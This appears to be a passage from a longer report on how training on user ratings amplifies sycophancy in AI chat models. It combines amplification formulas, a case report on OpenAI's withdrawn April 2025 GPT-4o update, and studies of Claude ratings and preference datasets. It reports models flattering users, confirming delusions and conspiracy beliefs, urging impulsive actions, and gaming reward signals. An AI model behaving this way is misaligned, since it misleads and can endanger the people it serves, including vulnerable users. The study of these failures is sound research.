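This gives 8.5 points in the example instead of the exact 9.1. The rule is useful because a company can estimate the reward gap by scoring some answers, without training anything. But at higher pressure the rule can give the wrong direction, because e^(βr) puts increasing weight on the highest rewards in each group.

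The grovelling answers had a low enough average reward to make the reward gap negative, so the mean-gap condition predicts less agreement. With a starting rate of 30%, this prediction is correct only under very weak pressure, with β below about 0.06. At β = 1 the rate of agreement rises to 42%, because training removes the grovelling answers almost immediately and increases the share of politely supportive ones, which raters mildly prefer to corrections. Strong preferences for correction therefore do less to prevent sycophancy than the negative reward gap suggests if raters apply them only to the worst kinds of agreement.

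Shapira and colleagues give a case of the opposite reversal, where stronger optimisation first increases agreement and then reduces it. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while corrections have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred, which is excellent and has a reward of 5. The average correction has a reward of only 0.05, so agreement rises at first, from 30% to 39% at β = 0.5. It falls to 32% at β = 1, and to 1% at β = 2 because most answers are now excellent corrections. Strong optimisation can therefore improve honesty, provided that the starting model sometimes writes a very good correction and raters recognise it.

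Companies can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. Theorem 3 gives a similar covariance formula for this method, called *best-of-N* selection. Selection depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the reward gap makes no difference. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time would show an agreeing answer with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% with four candidates and 97% with ten. In practice, the rewards of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the effect is normally smaller.

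### Several reward signals

Companies usually combine user feedback with other signals, and some of these favour correction. Suppose a second signal, such as a check of factual accuracy, has a reward gap of −0.6. If user feedback has weight w and the accuracy signal has weight 1 − w, the combined gap is

0.405w − 0.6(1 − w),

which is zero at w = 0.6 / 1.005, or about 60%.

| Weight on user feedback | Combined reward gap | Agrees at β = 10 (from 30%) |
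|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.198 | 6% |
| 50% | −0.097 | 14% |
| 60% | +0.003 | 31% |
| 70% | +0.104 | 55% |
| 80% | +0.204 | 77% |

With the weight at 50%, training makes the model more willing to correct people, and at 70% it makes the model agree with them more than half the time. Only the weight differs between the two cases. The users' opinions and the bias in each signal are the same.

The threshold depends on both gaps. If the accuracy signal were half as strong, with a gap of −0.3, user feedback would need only about 43% of the weight to favour agreement. Many requests have almost no accuracy signal. A checker can mark down an answer that confirms a wrong date, but it has much less basis for judging an answer when somebody asks whether their poem is good or whether they should leave their job. The accuracy gap is then close to zero, and even a small weight on user feedback favours agreement.

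### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested two parts of this with public models. In the first test, they measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added one of two kinds of pressure. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the assistant has already answered, and the user replies that the answer doesn't seem right and asks whether the assistant is sure.

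Each prompt received 128 answers, 64 generated with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The reward gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar across reward models and benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

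Agreement got a higher average reward than correction on a substantial minority of prompts. This supports the claim that the problem is common, but it doesn't show that these reward models favour agreement overall.

The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two instructions produce responses that differ in style as well as content, and reward models may simply give higher scores to a confident, encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hard to call a failure.

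The second test checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. It divided the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative gap, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. This is partly true by construction, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on deliberately contrasting answers from one model predicts how selection changes the ordinary answers of another.

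They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns only one pair of models.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe an ideal case with unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit any pattern in it, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons and make mistakes, which strong optimisation can exploit. Meta's version 12 may be an example, since its reward model scored it highly while real users' engagement fell. Shapira and colleagues accept that such effects could alter the predicted amplification. The percentages in the tables above therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any particular company's product. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose as a remedy was derived under the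 same ideal conditions.

The theorems also cover only the change from the starting policy, which may already be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is for three families of open models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a difference that matches the two kinds of prompt in the tests. Models defer to a claim in the question before any post-training, but the tendency to give up an answer when the user objects mostly appears during post-training. Preference training can therefore explain more of the second behaviour than of the first, although the earlier training on example answers could also contribute to the second.

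A small increase in sycophancy during preference training doesn't prove that the preferences are harmless, because the increase also depends on the model's starting rate of sycophancy, p, through the factor p(1 − p). At β = 1, the same 60–40 preference in the ratings raises a model's rate of agreement with false claims from 90% to only 93%, but from 50% to 60%.

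## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on its users' ratings, released it to everyone, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the withdrawal. In November 2025 the New York Times published an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company and the newspaper agree on the outline but differ on some details relevant to the cause.

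### Timeline

OpenAI gives most of these dates in its longer explanation, the post of 2 May:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
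| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer explanation |

Changing the *system prompt*, the instructions that the company places before every conversation, requires no training, so it was the fastest fix available. OpenAI says it removed much of the harm, but a prompt can only counteract a habit that the model has already learned. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports comments by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and nobody can simply switch it off. OpenAI restored the old version for free users first, and for paying users later that Tuesday.

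Users had little warning. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It doesn't mention that the company had trained the model on thumbs ratings. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected it to be fairly subtle.

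Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on release that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but he conceded that it "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery). On the Sunday night he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", in a post quoted by BGR. By his own account, the problem began before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

### What the model did

Flattery was only part of it. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

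Users posted examples. Willison (2025) highlighted one from a Reddit user, who reported that ChatGPT had called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and encouraged an investment of $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious cases. One user told the model that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user reported that, after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

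People share screenshots like these because they are extreme, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model behaved this way. OpenAI hasn't published a rate for this version or the one before it, but its own description confirms the direction of the change.

The withdrawn version was in general use for about four days, so some of the harm that people associate with GPT-4o can't have come from this update. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. It describes people who used the chatbot for hours a day throughout the spring and summer, and one teenager who had begun talking to it about suicide in March.

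### The cause that OpenAI gives

OpenAI says the update combined several candidate improvements, including ones concerning user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each may have helped make the model more sycophantic when they were combined.

OpenAI's post explains the user feedback change in most detail. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Giving user feedback more weight in a combined reward causes this kind of dilution. OpenAI also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which likely amplified the shift. The post doesn't explain what the primary signal measures or how much weight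 any signal had.

Changes that look harmless alone can still tip the balance together. Suppose the old mix of signals had a reward gap of −0.10, so that training favoured correction, and each of three changes adds 0.06 to the gap. These numbers are made up, but the formula from the theory of amplification gives the results for a model that starts out agreeing with false claims 30% of the time, under an optimisation pressure of β = 10:

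| Changes included | Reward gap | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 14% |
| Any one | −0.04 | 22% |
| Any two | +0.02 | 34% |
| All three | +0.08 | 49% |

With any single change, training still makes the model more willing to correct people than it was at the start. A team that tested each change separately could reasonably approve all of them. The example simplifies by treating every change as an addition to the reward. Memory probably instead gives the model information about the user that it can agree with. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

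OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two posts, gives a simpler explanation. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the longer post calls the thumbs signal "additional" and says this update introduced it. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first use of the data in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Both posts could be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose training examples, so we can't tell how new the thumbs signal was.

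User preference had affected earlier releases. In August 2024 OpenAI justified a GPT-4o update by saying ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" it, and admitted it couldn't describe exactly how the responses differed.

Other employees pointed to other causes. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. If so, some of the flattery came from written instructions rather than ratings. The success of the Sunday night fix doesn't settle the cause, because a better prompt can also suppress a tendency that came from training.

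Georgetown Law calls the episode *reward hacking*, in which a model scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. The term fits from OpenAI's point of view, since the company didn't want flattery. But readers could take it to mean that the model tricked the rating system, and as far as anyone has reported, the users who pressed thumbs-up did like the answers.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

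OpenAI had several checks before release, and each had a different weakness.

- **Offline evaluations** covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, that weren't yet part of the release process.
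- **Safety evaluations** that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. Here the users were ordinary people who asked for an opinion on a business plan or told the model about their anger.
- **The A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in these tests.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing.

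The A/B test couldn't have worked as an independent check, because it measured the same user preferences as the new reward signal. If users like flattery and training increases it, the test result improves as the problem gets worse. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion. A/B tests do catch some failures, as one did with Meta's version 12, but only those that users dislike or that make them use the product less.

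The measurements were favourable, and only a few expert testers felt a vague unease about the model. OpenAI launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let such judgements by testers block future launches. I wouldn't conclude that testers' instincts are generally more reliable than measurements, since we only know about this disagreement because the testers turned out to be right.

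### What the New York Times adds

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. Some of the employees interviewed spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

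For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's posts focus on the ratings used in training, but user preference could also have shaped the product through the A/B test, which selected for what users liked, as Meta's tests do. If some candidates flattered people more than others, and users liked flattery, the test would tend to favor a more flattering one.

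The reporting also conflicts with OpenAI's account in three places.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is more specific than the feeling among testers, described in OpenAI's post, that something was "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post suggests.

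The newspaper article gives a single cause. It reports that teams examined the ingredients of HH after the release and found that "the culprit" was giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's post names several changes and says only that each "may" have contributed. The article doesn't say who reached its conclusion or what tests they ran.

**The restored version.** OpenAI describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses". The article identifies it as GG, the version from late March. GG was one of the updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic, so the rollback undid only the latest step of the drift. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

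### Would a per-user limit have changed anything?

Per-user limits would probably have helped very little. None of these reports mentions fake accounts, a coordinated campaign, or a small group of people who supplied an unusual share of the ratings. OpenAI blames a signal that summarised its users' ordinary reactions.

With a per-user limit, an attack on this scale would also have been difficult. If one in a hundred weekly users had rated an answer +1 or −1, and each user had counted once, attackers would have needed about 500,000 accounts to move the average by 0.2. But the limit would not have changed the average of the 5 million honest ratings.

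The same is true of the other causes that people have suggested.

| Possible cause | Who names it | Effect of counting each user once |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings as a reward signal | OpenAI, Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Reduces the influence of people who rate often, and leaves a preference that most raters share |
| Memory | OpenAI | None, because each person's memories affect their own conversations |
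| Fresher data | OpenAI | Unclear, because OpenAI doesn't describe the data |
| System message | McLaughlin | None, because OpenAI writes it |
| Choosing the version that won the A/B test | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Little, because a daily return rate already counts each user once a day |

Clipping the scores wouldn't have helped either, since a thumbs-up has no size to reduce.

The best argument for a per-user limit is that counting each person once could have removed the bias if it came mainly from a few heavy users. OpenAI hasn't published how its ratings were distributed across accounts, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. There is some reason to think heavy users are different. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and power users'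 conversations had more emotional content.

The A/B result is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks. People in the test liked HH and returned to it more often, but HH differed from its predecessor in several ways. They may have come back because it solved their problems or remembered their projects, so the result doesn't prove that they liked the flattery. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to include a version with the same skills and less flattery in the same test.

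### What remains unknown

The standard way to find the cause of a change like this is an *ablation*, in which the company retrains the model with one ingredient removed and compares the results. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports an ablation. The longer post, published a week after the release, offers only an early assessment. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries, with no technical details of its fixes, and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

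Even an ablation might not show exactly how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal if several changes interact. In the made-up example above, adding one change to the old recipe raises the rate of agreement by about 9 percentage points, from 14% to 22%. Removing the same change from the full update lowers it by about 14 points, from 49% to 34%. The three changes' contributions add up to about 26 points by the first method and 43 by the second, while the actual rise is 35. OpenAI could still report the results for every combination. That would take eight versions for three changes, and the real update contained more than three.

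We also don't know how much the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and published no before-and-after measurement, so we can't tell whether HH was much worse than GG or only slightly worse but more noticeable. Without that measurement and the weights of the signals, we can't use the case to test the formulas for amplification. The case is consistent with them, but also with a bad system message and a model that had been sycophantic for months.

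This limits what the case can show about where flattery comes from. GPT-4o already flattered people before April, and the studies that trace this to earlier stages of training could be right. The case is much better evidence for a narrower claim, that honest users approved of a version the company itself considered harmful, and that the company released it because of their approval.

### How the public found the problem

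The users who tried HH in the A/B test liked it, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it became generally available. Both can be true because a small minority of users can produce many complaints. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had posted a complaint, there would have been 50,000 complaints, with almost no effect on an average rating.

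Complaints also carry information that ratings lack, because a screenshot lets other people read the question and the answer. Those readers aren't the ones being flattered, so they can more easily see that ChatGPT was wrong to tell one user, who had asked in jest, that a plan to open a soggy cereal café had "potential". A user who sees only their own conversation may take the praise as a fair opinion of their work, but will probably realise that it means nothing after seeing twenty other people receive the same praise.

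Ratings helped hide the fault, but thumbs-down ratings may also have helped reveal it. OpenAI monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" over that weekend, and it doesn't say which of these convinced it. Public complaints work best for catching crude flattery. Georgetown Law cites experts who warn that a model could learn subtler forms that are harder to detect, and people don't post screenshots of flattery that they believe. If HH had been only a little more agreeable than GG, it might still be in use, as GG was for months.

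The people who complain are also a small and unrepresentative group. Three months later, protests from users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction.

### Users ask for GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Protests spread on Reddit and X within hours. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), Altman relented within five days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

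Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found the same difference when it tested both models in the ChatGPT interface, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The size of the difference is uncertain because GPT-5's results through OpenAI's programming interface (API) reversed between tests in mid-August and early October. Still, the protesters seem to have been asking for the more sycophantic model.

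That doesn't mean they were asking for sycophancy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 posts on X from the first wave of protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, about 13% described practical dependence, such as workflows built around it, and about 6% expressed both. Other posts objected to losing the choice. OpenAI (2026) similarly reports that the subscribers who persuaded the company said they needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

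These posts come only from people who cared enough to write under a campaign's hashtag, so they can't show what most users wanted. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a longer period of the same campaign and has the same problem. It is also missing deleted and protected posts.

OpenAI says the feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. A fairly small group thus influenced later models by protesting in public, and a cap on ratings does not limit that kind of influence. Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by year's end.

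OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the decision.

The company justified the retirement by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the demand. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by To Vima, explains that the model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. The report also attributes the decision to GPT-4o's potential for harm, which officials said in internal meetings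 they had found difficult to contain.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. This may be partly right, but people also protest when a company takes away a product that was good for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. Lawyers for other users allege that the same model put engagement before safety. Measures of attachment and return rates can't distinguish between these cases.

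Software developers kept access to the model for longer. OpenAI scheduled the oldest developer version to shut down on 23 October 2026, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that month, and lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the remaining dated versions of the text model. Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that they could keep using it without OpenAI running it.

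## Observation: what ratings and engagement data from real products reward

OpenAI has not published the ratings behind the GPT-4o update, but Anthropic has published a study of its own users' ratings. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and then more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

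The study looks beyond flattery to *situational disempowerment*, which a person suffers to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms. The example and rates in this table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

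| Form | What could happen | Someone deciding whether to leave a job | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user ends up with false beliefs | Claude gives them a wrong idea of which other roles would suit them | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral and personal judgments to the assistant | They start to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
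| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | They send a cover letter by Claude that leaves out their real motives | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Personal subjects carry the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

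The most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophancy. Users brought a theory, such as that colleagues or government agencies were following them, and Claude confirmed it, sometimes in capital letters. Claude rarely invented facts. Most of these users wanted validation and built on what they got, and the claims usually grew during the conversation.

One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. The rates are therefore rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise estimates.

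### Ratings of potential and of actual harm

Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up among their ratings than the average rated conversation. This held for all three forms and in every subject area the researchers checked. A company that used these ratings as its reward signal would risk training the model towards such conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message. Among the 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% showed signs of actual reality distortion and 0.018% showed signs of actual action distortion. The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion in these conversations, though they found some in the rated sample. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say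 so.

Ratings were well below average when users showed signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used.

Conversations with actual reality distortion kept an above-average rating. Most of these users still believed what Claude had confirmed, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators over it. So users' ratings can reflect a harm they have noticed, but if they still hold a false belief, the conversation looks like a success. Asking them again a week later would help catch messages they regret, but would do little to catch false beliefs such as an imagined conspiracy. By the study's count, the second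 problem is more than two and a half times as common as the first.

Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might reflect one useful answer among fifty. They also had no alternative answer to compare. Suppose that, whatever Claude tells them, distressed people who ask about a relationship press thumbs-up 75% of the time and others who ask about relationships do so 65% of the time. If Claude validates distressed people more often, validating conversations will be rated higher even though validation didn't affect the ratings. Length could have a similar effect, because many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike the answers don't usually stay that long.

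The ratings do support the weaker claim that users either didn't notice this behaviour or didn't dislike it. Otherwise, the ratings should have been lower than they were.

The analysis also cannot show how many users produced the result, because the researchers did not track users across conversations. The extra approval could come from a tendency that many users share, which a per-user limit would not affect, or from a few users who rate constantly, whose influence it would reduce.

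### A test of Anthropic's reward model

Companies rarely train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model (which they call a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that end with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a dubious claim that the user wants confirmed. The researchers kept 360 of those that most often drew such a reply from a smaller model instructed to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers used the reward model for best-of-N selection among them.

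As N rose, the share of disempowering answers stayed roughly level. For comparison, the team ran the same selection with two artificial reward models, one that always picked a disempowering answer if there was one and one that always avoided them. Anthropic's real reward model did neither, and it lacked the bias that the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness.

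This is mildly reassuring, but a neutral reward model still leaves the model trained on it as disempowering as it was at the start. An average that shows no preference can also hide prompts that favor opposite kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found that agreement had the higher reward on 30–40% of their prompts. The grader was also noisy, and sometimes rated two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

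### Comparisons between two answers

Unlike the Claude ratings, some datasets record people's choices between answers to the same prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta audited three such datasets in October 2026. Their main concern was that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun.

A language model graded the answers. It first labelled each claim in the user's message as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then gave each answer an agreeability score on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The *margin* is the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

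| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, answering as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

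Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak, and found that it was often strongest where agreement was warranted:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
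| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few | too few | −7.7 |

They also counted answers that wrongly agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer did this in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. Voters showed a stronger dislike of answers that wrongly challenged the user. Only the rejected answer did this in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. Much of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when one is right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on these choices could still learn to favor agreement in general.

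A weak preference can also have a large effect once training amplifies it. Pairs in which both answers agree wrongly, or neither does, contain no information about whether people prefer wrong agreement. In Chatbot Arena the agreeing answer won 55% of the remaining pairs. Treating that share as the split of opinion in the amplification formula gives these results for a model that starts out agreeing with false claims 30% of the time:

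| Dataset | Wrongly agreeing answer wins | Agrees at β = 1 | at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 37% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 35% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 50.4% | 30% | 33% |

This illustration assumes that the answers in a pair differ only in agreement, but those in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and also differ in style and accuracy. It also leaves out every other reward signal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on the human choices in these datasets, so they didn't observe how much sycophancy training on those choices would produce. Their audit weakens the claim that people generally prefer flattery, but it can't establish that the preference they found is harmless.

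### Who is asked, and how

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer the more supportive answer (a margin of +23.4), while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly towards the less supportive one (−2.3). In one of the moral scenarios in the Meta team's materials, a tenant plans to create several accounts and destroy their landlord's ratings after the landlord ignored black mould until the tenant's daughter fell ill.

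Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, usually to a question of their own, while Community Alignment annotators take part in a project about differences in values and may think more about what a good answer should do. Language does not explain the difference between the datasets, because the English part of Community Alignment has an even smaller overall margin, at +0.7.

The stakes of a claim also had opposite effects in the two datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, possibly because a crowdworker who imagines being the user can weigh the risk calmly, while someone with a real problem wants support. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more is consistent with this explanation. The evidence for the conjecture is mixed,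 though, because the overall margin is larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

The preference for agreeable answers was also generally stronger among users who seemed defensive or wanted validation, and Chatbot Arena had the largest share of such users. When Arena users invited criticism and their claim was invalid, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (a margin of −3.5).

Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is most like the feedback a chat product collects, because the same person asks the question and judges the answers. Its large margin on invalid moral claims is consistent with the Claude ratings, where users approved of conversations in which Claude passed judgment on their partners and relatives.

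The overall direction of the margins is more reliable than the figure for any particular kind of claim. Each of those figures rests on more than 100 comparisons, but the table of margins doesn't give the exact number. With only about 100, and half of the pairs differing in agreeability, a margin of 23 points would be uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used two other language models as graders. All three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset, but any two of them agreed on which answer in a pair was more validating only 54–61% of the time.

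### Agreement without user ratings

The other two experiments in the Meta study concern causes that no limit on user feedback could affect. The first replaced human raters with a language model that scored answers against a written rubric. The team looked for 20 values that sound desirable but were likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

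Each value also had an opposite rubric, which rewarded its reverse. After 1,000 training steps on a small open model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% under their opposites. This gap of 2.95 points had grown from 0.34 points at step 10. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that badly written rubrics can cause sycophancy, but because of how the values were selected, it doesn't measure how often they do.

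The second experiment involved no training. The team gave 14 finished models a question containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. Placing the matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase with the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

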